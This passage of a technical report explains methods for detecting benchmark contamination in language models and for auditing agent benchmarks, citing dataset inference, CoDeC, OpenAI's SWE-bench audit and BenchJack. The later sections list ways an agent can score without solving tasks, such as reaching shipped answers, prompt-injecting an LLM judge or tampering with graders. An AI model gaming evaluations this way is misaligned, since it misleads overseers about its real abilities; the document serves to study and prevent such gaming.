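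Detecting a small difference in scores requires many texts. Suppose the suspected texts score on average 0.1 standard deviations higher than the unseen ones, which is far too little to notice in a single text. With 50 texts in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/50) = 0.2, twice the size of the effect. With 1,000 in each group, it is about 0.045, and a difference of 0.1 or more would occur by chance in about one in 80 audits.

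Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia using 20 parts of the Pile, which has an official split between training and validation texts. The method distinguished training from validation texts in every part at their threshold of *p* < 0.1. When they compared two sets of unseen texts, *p* was always above 0.5.

The hard part is finding an unseen set that matches the suspected texts in everything except whether the model saw them. Otherwise, the *t*-test will pick up some other difference. An author who suspects that a company trained on her novels might have unpublished drafts to use. The makers of a benchmark would need unreleased questions written by the same people under the same instructions. Few published benchmarks have such questions, although the makers of new ones could easily hold some back.

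*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) describes a later variant that tries to generate the missing set. The auditor trains a small language model on part of the suspected data and has it generate new endings for the remaining texts. One classifier then tries to tell the real endings from the generated ones using only the text, while a second also uses the familiarity scores. If the second classifier does better, the audited model has probably seen the real endings. In the paper's tests, a benchmark-sized dataset was too small to train a model that generated good enough endings.

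### Do other examples help or hurt?

Zawalski and colleagues propose CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), a method that needs no unseen set. It relies on the fact that language models usually do better on a kind of text when first given an example of it. But if a model has already been trained on a dataset, another example from it helps little and may interfere with what the model has memorised.

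One of their examples used a Pythia model that was never trained on GSM8K. The researchers measured the probability of each token in a question about the number of students in a class, then measured it again with the ball-game question placed in front. The two questions have different subjects but similar wording and structure, and most tokens in the class question became more probable. When the researchers did the same with two abstracts of physics papers from Pythia's training data, nearly every token became less probable.

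For each item *x*, the change in confidence is

Δ(*x*) = average log-probability with the example − average log-probability without it,

and the CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ(*x*) is negative. If confidence falls on 850 of 1,000 questions, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and scores below 60% as no evidence, with an unclear range in between. Very mixed datasets can reach 60% without any contamination, since a random example from them is little help with the next item. The researchers therefore advise comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers.

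They tested Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers had deliberately trained it on GSM8K's training questions and removed training texts that overlapped heavily with the test questions. CoDeC gave 100% for the training questions and 27% for the test questions. The 100% was for a version with 1.5 billion parameters. For the 72-billion-parameter version, CoDeC gave only 45% on the same training questions, which the researchers' own thresholds would count as no evidence that the model had trained on them. They suggest that larger models depend less on memorised patterns.

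CoDeC can detect some contamination that an n-gram search would miss. Training Pythia on rephrased versions of a benchmark raised its CoDeC score on the original questions. However, CoDeC responds to familiarity with a type of text. A model trained on part of MMLU also got high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it had never seen. A high score may therefore mean that the developer used similar practice questions, which many people would consider fair.

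The method also fails on models that no longer continue ordinary text well. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its training for chat and reasoning made it tend to end the text and start a conversation.

### Replacing probabilities with answers

Many companies don't give customers token probabilities. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea behind CoDeC to work without them. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a text and checks whether it produces the correct next token, both with and without other examples placed before the text. The score is the number of tokens that the model gets right without the examples but wrong with them, divided by the number that change from right to wrong or wrong to right.

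The examples corrected 2 tokens and spoiled 11 in a patent text from Pythia's training data, for a score of 85% (11/13). In a patent text from 2025, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 9% (1/11).

Only about one token in ten changes, so testing every position would waste most of the queries. The method instead tests 16 positions per text, chosen from the words that the text shares with the examples. An audit of 100 texts takes at most 3,200 queries. On 11 open models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen datasets with an average AUC of 0.95.

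This method requires prefill, which lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply. Some providers have removed this feature from newer models. Even with prefill, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied like chat assistants instead of continuing the text, so the researchers consider those results unreliable.

Another approach requires training the model further, which some companies let customers do as a paid service. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) splits the suspected dataset in two, trains the model on one part and measures how much its output changes on the other. The change is larger if the original training included the dataset.

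### Comparing scores on similar tests

All of these methods are meant to establish whether the model saw the test. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) instead defines contamination by its effect. Under this definition, a model is contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than its performance on similar questions would predict.

A direct comparison of two scores would be misleading, because one test may simply be harder. ConStat therefore uses a group of reference models that have taken both tests. A curve fitted to their results shows which score on the benchmark normally goes with a given score on the reference test. If *H* is this curve, the estimated effect is

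δ = (score on the benchmark) − *H*(score on the reference test).

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference test. Models with that score normally get 37% on the benchmark, but this one gets 72%, so δ is 35 points. A bootstrap over both the questions and the reference models shows whether a gap that large could be due to chance.

The choice of reference test determines what a gap means:

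- With *rephrased questions*, it suggests that the model learned the exact wording.
- With *new questions of the same kind*, it suggests that the model learned these particular questions but not how to solve others like them.
- With *another benchmark for the same skill*, it may only mean that the model is used to this benchmark's style and format.

Dekoninck and colleagues applied all three to 20 well-known models of the time. None did significantly worse on rephrased questions. Mistral 7B scored 39.0% on GSM8K, about 8 points higher than predicted from its results on new questions of the same kind. The largest gap was 36 points, for Microsoft's Phi-2 on GSM8K compared with another mathematics test, MathQA. The researchers don't attribute this gap to leaked questions. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA requires an immediate choice between options, which puts a small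 model trained to reason at a disadvantage.

ConStat thus measures how much a model's score is inflated, but doesn't establish that the model was trained on the test. It would also flag a model chosen from thousands because it happened to score well. If all the reference models saw the same leaked questions, the curve already includes the benefit, so another model with the same advantage looks normal. This matters less to someone who wants to know which of two models is better than to someone who needs to know whether either can really do the task.

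### Asking the model to recite the test

*Elicited recall* gives the most direct evidence available from a model's answers alone. The auditor gives the model part of a test item, or just its name, and asks for the rest. Oren and colleagues describe two early versions from 2023. One prompted GPT-3 and GPT-4 to write out test examples word for word. The other gave a model the beginning of an item and used GPT-4 to judge how closely the continuation matched the original.

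If a model can reproduce details of a test, that is evidence it was trained on the test only if it could not have produced them another way. A programmer who reads a good bug report may write the same one-line fix as the original author, and a question can accidentally contain its own answer. Failure to reproduce the details does little to show that the model wasn't trained on the test, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, and may refuse to recite text it has memorized.

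### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used elicited recall on a much larger scale for the audit it published in February 2026. It had become suspicious when its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

One of these was a change to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI connects this to Django's release notes. These are ordinary documentation that reveals part of the answer, so the model could have picked up the parameter without being trained on SWE-bench.

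To find out how widespread such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identification number, description, gold patch and tests.
2. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it knew. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the model's reply, and adjust its strategy after each answer.
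3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong".
4. For every "strong" case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much itself.
5. OpenAI's staff read the "strong" examples that they published.

The second judge was necessary because GPT-5 had access to the gold patch throughout. If GPT-5 had mentioned a new function's name in its question, the other model could have repeated the name without remembering anything.

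Gemini's is the most convincing of the three published examples because the prompt contained only the task's number. The output included a description of the bug, in which Django's username check wrongly accepted a line break at the end of a name, along with the corrected pattern and the exact line numbers of the change.

GPT-5.2 received more help, because the question quoted a part of the task description saying that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. Anyone who knew the code could have guessed most of the fix from that. But GPT-5.2 also included a check for a missing password, exactly as in the gold patch, which the hint had not mentioned.

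Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and four lines of code that the fix had removed. Claude could have learned those lines from any older copy of Astropy, so this example is better evidence that it had memorised the library's code than that it had seen the fix.

An n-gram search finds almost no contamination in SWE-bench, but a model could still have been trained on the fixes. Xu and colleagues found that at most 0.2% of its items were dirty in any of the collections they searched, and the bulletin's latest crawl shows 0.0%. Both figures come from searching general web crawls for the text of the bug reports. The fixes are in the projects' own code, which, as OpenAI points out, many developers use for training.

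OpenAI's audit also produced a separate finding about faulty tests, which has nothing to do with training data. Engineers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | A test imports a function whose name the description never mentions |
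| Tests check things the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original change fixed three bugs, and the description covers one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | – |

The 59.4% refers to the 138 tasks the engineers examined, so it amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The engineers looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with, where faults are likely to be more common, so the rate for the other 362 is unknown and probably lower.

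Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two can also interact. When a test requires a name that the description omits, a good programmer without inside knowledge will usually fail, while a model that remembers the original fix can pass, so scores on such tasks reflect memory more than skill. This was OpenAI's main reason for concluding that further gains on SWE-bench Verified mostly reflect exposure to the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, although a later OpenAI audit found many faulty tasks there too.

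The published evidence shows that the models had memorized some of the answers, but not how large the problem is. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks received a "strong" rating for any of the three models, so readers can't calculate what fraction of the tasks was exposed or whether one model was more contaminated than another. It says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but doesn't report how much this raised their scores. If GPT-5.2 owed all 31 surprising successes to memory, they would account for 6.2 percentage points of its score. OpenAI gives evidence of this for one of them, and memory may also have helped with easier tasks.

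The audit also has no published control. GPT-5 had the gold patch and 15 turns per task, so it might have drawn a few correct guesses from a model that had never seen the fix. OpenAI could check this by running the same procedure on bugs fixed after the three models' training ended. The share of those bugs rated "strong" would show how often the procedure counts a good guess as memorization.

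## How reliable are the tests for training on the benchmark?

Researchers can check these tests by running them on models whose training data are public. Most of the methods' developers did this with Pythia, a simple case because its training had only one stage and the Pile supplies plenty of text for comparison. Zarzecki and colleagues made the check more like a real audit by using roughly benchmark-sized sets of texts and 25 models, most of which had gone through later stages of training, as commercial models do.

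They tested dataset inference, its variant that generates the missing unseen texts, and CoDeC. The right answer was known in 335 cases, and the methods gave it in 201 of them (60%). Most of the right answers were "not trained", so someone who always said "not trained", without running any test, would have been right more often:

| Method | Correct | Always answering "not trained" |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | 96 of 144 (67%) |
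| Variant with generated texts | 25 of 47 (53%) | 28 of 47 (60%) |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| All three | 201 of 335 (60%) | 220 of 335 (66%) |

This comparison is a little harsh, because always answering "not trained" would never identify a model that was trained on the benchmark, and because an unclear CoDeC score counts as wrong. The researchers also used default settings, and tuning might have helped. But the three methods failed for different reasons, and tuning would probably not fix all of them.

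*Dataset inference* did well when it had a matching set of unseen data. On Pythia it was right in 28 of 32 cases, and in the other four it failed to detect training on web pages from Common Crawl. It did worse on models that developers had trained further for medicine, detecting MedQA's training questions in none of the seven models and MedMCQA's in four.

The variant with generated texts had only 2,000 documents to train its generator on. A classifier could tell the generated endings from real ones by the text alone, with an AUC of about 0.88 on web pages. That left little room for the familiarity scores to show memorization, and adding them raised the AUC only to about 0.90. When the generator had almost all of the relevant text to learn from, the AUC for the text alone fell to about 0.55, and the method got 23 of the 32 Pythia cases right instead of 12.

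As in its developers' own tests, *CoDeC* detected what kind of text a model had been trained on, but not which texts of that kind. On Pythia, it flagged every set of training documents, but also every set of test documents. OLMo 2's training data, which is public, includes GSM8K's practice questions but not its test questions. CoDeC flagged the practice questions for one of the model's three sizes and the test questions for two.

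### How a mismatched reference set causes a false alarm

Dataset inference also raised false alarms on OLMo 2. It flagged the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, for all three sizes of the model, although the developers had used neither set. It compared them with the test questions from the same benchmarks, and Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of questions differ in difficulty, style or the way people wrote them.

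A small difference is enough. Let *n* be the number of questions in each set, and measure everything in standard deviations of the familiarity score. The *t*-test then gives, on average,

*t* = (effect of memory + difference between the sets) / √(2/*n*).

The result depends only on the sum of the two terms. Suppose a model has seen neither set, but scores 0.1 higher on the suspected questions because their wording is simpler. With 1,000 questions in each set, *t* is about 2.2 and *p* is about 0.013, well below the threshold of 0.1. With 5,000 in each, *t* is 5 and *p* is below one in a million. Collecting more questions therefore makes a false alarm more likely. If the suspected questions had the harder wording instead, the difference could hide a real effect of memory from the auditor.

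An auditor can train a classifier to distinguish the benchmark from the reference set using only their text, with no output from the audited model. If the classifier can tell them apart, the sets differ in content, and a positive result may have nothing to do with training. An auditor could also repeat the comparison on a model too old to have seen either set. For a new benchmark, the makers can create the best reference set by permanently withholding a random share of the questions, because chance alone then decides which questions fall into which set.

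### How many questions an audit needs

Even with a perfect reference set, an audit can be too small to find anything. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that is really there. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out the power of an audit from the exposed fraction α, the number of questions *m*, and the *efficacy* *e* of the score that the auditor uses:

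*e* = |average score of seen questions − average score of unseen questions| / standard deviation of the unseen scores.

An efficacy of 0.5 means that training on a question moves its score by half a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread for trained-on and unseen questions, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64.

The required number of questions follows in three steps. If the model saw a fraction α of the benchmark, the average score of the whole benchmark moves by α*e* standard deviations. The standard error of an average over *m* questions is 1/√*m*, so the shift amounts to α*e*√*m* standard errors. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate requires a result 1.645 standard errors above normal, and for an 80% chance of getting there the true shift has to be another 0.841 larger. The sum is 2.486, which gives

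*m* = (2.486 / (α*e*))².

With an efficacy of 0.5 and an exposed fraction of 10%, *m* is (2.486 / 0.05)², or about 2,470 questions. A benchmark with 500 questions can reveal only exposed fractions above about 22%, which is 111 questions. These are the smallest fractions that an audit would detect with 80% power, according to the same formula:

| Efficacy | 100 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
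|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | none | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

"None" means that the audit would have less than 80% power even if the model had seen every question.

Exposure below these limits can still inflate a model's score. Suppose a model was trained on 20% of the questions in a 500-question test and would otherwise have answered half of those questions correctly. Memorization could add up to 10 percentage points to its score, and an audit with an efficacy of 0.5 would have less than an 80% chance of detecting the exposure.

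The table also assumes that the auditor knows exactly how the model scores on unseen questions. In practice the auditor estimates this from a sample of *n*₀ unseen questions, and *m* in the formula becomes 1 / (1/*m* + 1/*n*₀). With 250 unseen questions, this value stays below 250 however long the benchmark is, so at an efficacy of 0.5 the audit could not reliably detect an exposed fraction below about 31%.

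An efficacy of 0.5 seems realistic for benchmark questions. Shihab and colleagues trained small models on four copies of each text and measured efficacies between 0.46 and 0.59 for questions from SQuAD, and between 1.8 and 4.6 for Wikipedia articles. A method that performs well on encyclopedia text may therefore perform much worse on a benchmark.

The form in which a model saw the questions also matters. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model with 160 million parameters on SQuAD questions in four different forms. They subtracted the result of an identical training run without the questions, so that only the effect of the added text remained:

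| What the model saw | Difference between seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 |
| Words in a different order | 0.44 |
| Answers only | −0.01 |

By the formula, detecting the paraphrases would take about twice as many questions as detecting exact copies, and no number of questions would be enough to detect a true effect of zero. (The paraphrase run used fewer questions, because only 138 of 200 had an acceptable paraphrase, so the rows are not strictly comparable.)

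A better score can't always rescue a small audit. The paper measures how far the behaviour of a model differs between seen and unseen questions with

ρ² = E[(*p*₁/*p*₀ − 1)²],

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities of an observation for a seen and an unseen question, and the average runs over unseen questions. No score has an efficacy above ρ. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, no test of any kind has a power above

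0.05 + ½ √((1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1).

If ρ is 0.5 and the model saw 5% of a 500-question benchmark, the limit is about 35%. To do better, the auditor would need more questions or access that reveals more about the model.

### Where the formula fails

Shihab and colleagues found that when their formula prescribes a small number of questions, that number is too low. They took news or Wikipedia texts, split each collection at random and trained small models on one half. In the nine setups that passed their validity checks, the formula prescribed between 14 and 72 texts to detect an exposed fraction of 20%. Tests with that many texts should have detected the exposure 80% of the time, but in eight of the setups they detected it between 61% and 74% of the time. In the ninth they detected it 1% of the time, because the score that had worked best on the calibration texts did not work on the audited ones.

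The researchers suspect that the cause is a combination of the formula's normal approximation, which is least accurate for small samples, and a test that raises slightly fewer false alarms than it is allowed to. They did not separate the two effects. There is less evidence for larger samples, but it is less discouraging. In three runs with SQuAD questions, the formula gave sample sizes of 371, 208 and 301, and the audits reached 80% power at 512, 256 and 512. The researchers tried only sizes that double each time, so the true requirements could be lower. The figure of 2,470 above is best read as a rough estimate, more likely too low than too high.

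Their replacement for the formula is a planner that simulates the audit:

1. The auditor collects scores for texts that the model is known to have seen and for similar ones that it has not, and divides them into two halves.
2. From the first half, a program assembles many mock benchmarks in which 20% of the texts are seen, runs the real test on each, and looks for the smallest size that gives at least 80% power with some margin.
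3. The program repeats the simulation at that size on the second half. If the power is too low, it tries 1.5 times and then twice as many texts.

The planner gave a sample size for eight of the nine setups, and power at those sizes was between 78.5% and 92%. Two of the eight fell just under 80%, a shortfall that chance could explain. The sizes were typically about a third larger than the audit needed. In the ninth setup, where the formula's 22 texts had given a power of 1%, the planner found no size that worked.

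An audit can also be invalid for reasons that no sample size will cure. The researchers required the two sets of texts to look alike to a classifier that saw only the text, the scores of unseen texts to stay the same from one run to another, and the scores of seen texts to stay the same whatever the exposed fraction. They also counted near-duplicates as a single text. Several of their own experiments failed such checks:

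- In the first six setups, the seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and the classifier told them apart with an AUC of about 0.95.
- Three of the 12 later setups failed a stricter version of this check, although the texts came from the same collection.
- In two setups with SQuAD questions, the test raised an alarm in 29% and 57% of audits without any seen questions, instead of the intended 5%.

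The last failure is the most worrying for benchmark audits, because SQuAD was the only benchmark in these experiments. The paper also gives a guaranteed lower limit on the exposed fraction, but that limit was zero in every audit. Certifying a fraction of 10% to 20% would take thousands of texts at best and 79,000 at worst.

All the models in the study were small, with 1.4 billion parameters or fewer. A bigger limitation is that both the formula and the planner need examples that the audited model has definitely seen and others that it definitely has not. An outsider auditing a closed model generally has neither, so cannot calculate the audit's power. The auditor can still use the table of detectable fractions to state what efficacy would have been necessary.

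### When later training hides the signs

After a model has seen a test, further training can make a detection score less effective. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They trained models on half of the questions from six science and mathematics tests and checked whether ten detectors could tell that half from the other half.

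The researchers contaminated the models at two points. In stage I, the model was still learning to reason. It first learned from worked solutions, including solutions to the test questions, and then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for right answers. In stage II, the model already reasoned well, and training on the test questions was the last step.

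These are the average AUCs of the four detectors that did best at first. The last column averages over four models:

| Detector | Stage I, before reinforcement learning | Stage I, after it | Stage II |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Loss | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Min-K% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Max-K% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

LiRA compares the audited model with a reference model and assumes the auditor has access to data like the training data, which outsiders seldom have. The other three use only the audited model's probabilities. Five of the remaining six detectors were close to chance from the start, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.56.

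The reinforcement learning in the middle column used no test questions. It weakened the signs of contamination but left much of the contaminated model's score advantage. Before reinforcement learning, that model scored an average of 8.8 points higher than a model given the same training without the test questions. After both models went through reinforcement learning, the gap was still 5.0 points. Further training on worked solutions did not hide the signs in the same way, so the researchers rule out simple forgetting and attribute the effect to a component that many reinforcement learning methods share. A developer could use reinforcement learning to hide deliberate cheating. An honest developer could also hide contamination by accident, since reinforcement learning is a normal part of building such models.

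In stage II, scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points, depending on the model, but the detectors found little. Training raised the models' confidence about as much on the unseen half of the questions as on the seen half, so detectors that look for a gap between the two could barely detect one. Part of the rise in scores may come from real practice with this type of question, which also helps on unseen ones.

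Two of the six tests have only 30 questions each, so chance alone can move an AUC on them by about 0.1. Chance affects the averages less, and the drop occurred on nearly every test for the detectors in the table.

An audit of the whole benchmark may still work when the AUC for single questions is only 0.61, because it pools many weak signals. With normally distributed scores, a fall in AUC from 0.75 to 0.61 lowers the efficacy from about 1 to 0.4. By Shihab and colleagues' formula, the audit would then need about six times as many questions, and few benchmarks have enough.

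### What "no evidence of contamination" can mean

A developer or auditor who reports "no evidence of contamination" may be right that the model never saw the test. The same result can also come from:

- an exposed fraction too small for the number of questions;
- exposure in a form that leaves little trace, such as answers without questions;
- later training that weakened the signs;
- a reference set that differs from the test in a way that hides the effect.

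How much the result should change anyone's mind depends on the power. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model saw 10% of a 500-question benchmark, and otherwise that it saw none. With an efficacy of 0.5, the audit would detect such exposure about 30% of the time. A clean model passes in 95% of audits and a contaminated one in 70%, so after a pass the probability of contamination is

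0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 42%.

The audit has hardly changed the reader's estimate. If the question were whether the model saw 22% of the benchmark, the test would have 80% power, and a pass would lower the probability that the model saw that much from 50% to about 17%.

A useful report would therefore give the smallest exposed fraction that the audit could have reliably detected, the efficacy and how the auditor measured it, and the results of the validity checks. For example, an auditor could write, "With an efficacy of 0.5, measured on matched questions, this audit had an 80% chance of detecting an exposed fraction of 22% or more, and it found none." This result makes exposure of 22% or more less likely, but it doesn't show that the benchmark is clean.

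### Guarantees and disclosure

Some newer methods limit a particular kind of error instead of trying to settle whether a model is contaminated. Shihab and colleagues describe one called FTD, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026. FTD controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of errors among the cases a method picks out. If an evaluator uses such a method to pick 300 clean questions and sets the rate at 10%, no more than about 30 of them should be contaminated on average. The evaluator can then compute a score on those 300 alone.

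The guarantee doesn't cover how many clean questions the method will find, or how large a fraction of the benchmark could have been exposed without being detected. When the underlying score barely separates seen from unseen questions, a method that meets the guarantee can pick out only a few clean ones.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the opposite selection, picking out texts that the model has seen and limiting the share of false identifications among them. The limit held with several familiarity scores, including Min-K%. However, one of the test sets was Shi and colleagues' collection of old and new Wikipedia pages, which differ in subject and style as well as in whether the model saw them.

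Chai, Zhe and Sakuma (2026) point out in *When Benchmarks Leak* that removing contaminated questions changes the test, and that removal becomes unreliable when contamination is moderate or severe. Their method, DeconIEP, keeps all the questions. It makes small changes to the numbers that represent each question inside the model, to steer the model away from memorised answers. They report that this reduces performance on clean inputs only slightly. But the method requires access to the inside of the model and a second, less contaminated model to guide the changes, so evaluators must first know which model is less contaminated.

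Makers of a new benchmark can prepare for an audit by planting special items in the test data before they publish it, as *DyePack* does. Each item has a randomly chosen target answer. A model that trained on the file tends to give these answers, while any other model can match them only by luck, so the makers can calculate the false-alarm rate exactly. For example, with eight planted items and ten possible targets for each, a model that never saw the file would match four or more about once in 200 times. The auditor needs only the model's answers. The method doesn't help with benchmarks that are already public, and a low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee that the planted answers survive later training.

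Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests cannot yet replace disclosure of the training data. With the data, an auditor can look up each benchmark question and calculate the fraction the model saw, without a reference set or a power calculation. The disclosure has to be complete, though, and paraphrased questions remain hard to find. Wang and colleagues ask for less: they want developers to release more intermediate versions of their models. An auditor could then test a version from before reinforcement learning weakened the signs of training on the benchmark.

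Most commercial developers disclose too little for either check. When Zarzecki and colleagues applied dataset inference to models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, they had no training data to compare the results with. The method flagged every model family except Google's Gemma 3 for GSM8K's training questions, and they infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on those questions. They may be right, but the method had missed MedQA's training questions in all seven medical models.

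## Can an audit show that no hidden input remains?

An audit can't prove that no hidden input remains. A single answer file in one container is enough to prove that an evaluation has an undeclared input, but a clean audit shows only that the checks it used found nothing. For example, the test that detected no sign of GSM8K in Gemma 3's training doesn't rule out that the model was trained on it.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) distinguishes two reasons a fault can go unnoticed. The blindness is *incidental* if an available signal would reveal the fault but nobody has checked it, and *structural* if no available signal could reveal it. Adding checks helps only with incidental blindness. The future commits in SWE-bench's containers were an incidental case, since a single Git command lists them. Memorised answers are a structural case for someone who sees only a model's final score.

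A clean audit can still limit how common leaks are, provided the auditor picks tasks at random. If a check of *n* independent tasks finds nothing, then with 95% confidence the share of tasks with a leak is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) applies this bound to errors by AI agents. After twelve cases without an error, the error rate could still be as high as about 22%, and lowering the bound to 1% requires 299 such cases. Variants of the same case count as one case.

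The formula assumes that the check never misses a leak. If the check catches only half of all leaks, 299 clean tasks put an upper limit of about 2% on the leak rate, and if it catches none, they set no limit. The auditor therefore has to know how often the check misses leaks.

### Comparing the parts of a task

Many of the leaks described so far were found only after models had exploited them. Benchmark developers can look for leaks earlier, most simply with a checklist. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains one with 30 yes-or-no questions, covering points such as whether the agent can reach the grader and which permissions it has. A checklist directs attention to known weak points, but someone has to answer it again for every benchmark and every revision, and a mistaken "yes" looks the same as a correct one.

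Language models can do some of this reading. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment and asks it where they contradict one another. In one task, the instructions named one data file but the reference solution read another. The instructions thus omitted the file that determined the right answer, which makes it an undeclared input, though one that lowers scores.

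That task came from ScienceAgentBench, which nine subject experts had helped to review. BenchGuard found 12 defects in the benchmark, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. Experts had separately corrected 24 issues in a set of 50 bioinformatics tasks. Five models together exactly identified 20 of these issues, for under $15.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger-scale audit. Its tool, Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 14.1% for coding and 42.2% for safety tests. Most of these issues are ambiguous instructions, wrong reference answers or faulty graders rather than leaks. When people checked 56 of the major-issue flags, 73% were correct and another 18% were partly correct. ABA also misses issues.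 On Terminal-Bench 2, it found 14 of 21 that the maintainers had independently set out to fix. Because ABA makes both kinds of error, the true share of tasks with a major issue could be higher or lower than 25.7%.

ABA can read a task's files alone or together with traces of earlier runs. With the files alone, it caught on average only 53% of the major issues that it found when it also had the traces. Both sources mattered, because leaks in the test suite showed up mainly in the files and contamination during a run showed up only in the traces.

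### Attacking the benchmark

Someone still has to judge whether each problem reported by a checklist or a reading tool is real. BenchJack, the automated auditor that accompanies the 30-question checklist, avoids this by attacking the benchmark. It maps how the evaluation works, looks for flaws, and then tries to get the highest score it can without doing any of the tasks. If the score goes up, the flaw is real, because BenchJack has to use the benchmark's official procedure and only the information and actions that a model would have during a run.

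BenchJack looks for eight classes of flaw:

| Class | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs or interprets what the agent supplies |
| Prompt injection | The agent's output can sway a language model that acts as judge |
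| Weak string matching | Certain words earn credit without the work |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent can alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that it doesn't need |

Only the second class is a leak in itself, although poor isolation and excessive permissions can open one. The others mostly allow grader gaming.

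Wang, Li and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and WebArena. It reported 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. Shipping answers with the test was one of the main flaws in only two benchmarks, WebArena and MLE-Bench.

These results show only what an attacker could do. On SkillsBench, BenchJack could pass at least 90% of the tasks this way. AgentSpy found that agents used leaks far less often in real runs on the same benchmark.

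The repairs show that a benchmark can resist known attacks and still be exploitable. After a coding agent patched each of the ten benchmarks, the original attacks almost entirely stopped working. If the researchers had only repeated those attacks, they would have called nearly all ten fixed, but they ran BenchJack again and it found new exploits. Only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. The researchers attribute this to basic design choices, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment, which a patch to the code can't undo.

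After three rounds of attack and repair on the four better-designed benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. But the repairs responded to BenchJack's own attacks, so a different attacker might still find exploits.

### Checking what the tools do

All of these audits can miss a fault in the simulated tools that agents use. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, published an audit of such tools in September. It treats a tool's description as a contract:

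1. Someone turns each promise in the description into a condition that a program can test.
2. The program calls the tool in a fresh copy of the environment and compares the data before and after.
3. Each condition gets one of three verdicts: conforms, violates or untestable.
4. A person confirms each violation in the code, and a script traces which task scores could depend on it.

For example, τ²-bench, a customer service test, includes a tool that adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. According to its description, the line must be active, but someone had switched off that check in the code, so the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line and billed the customer $80.

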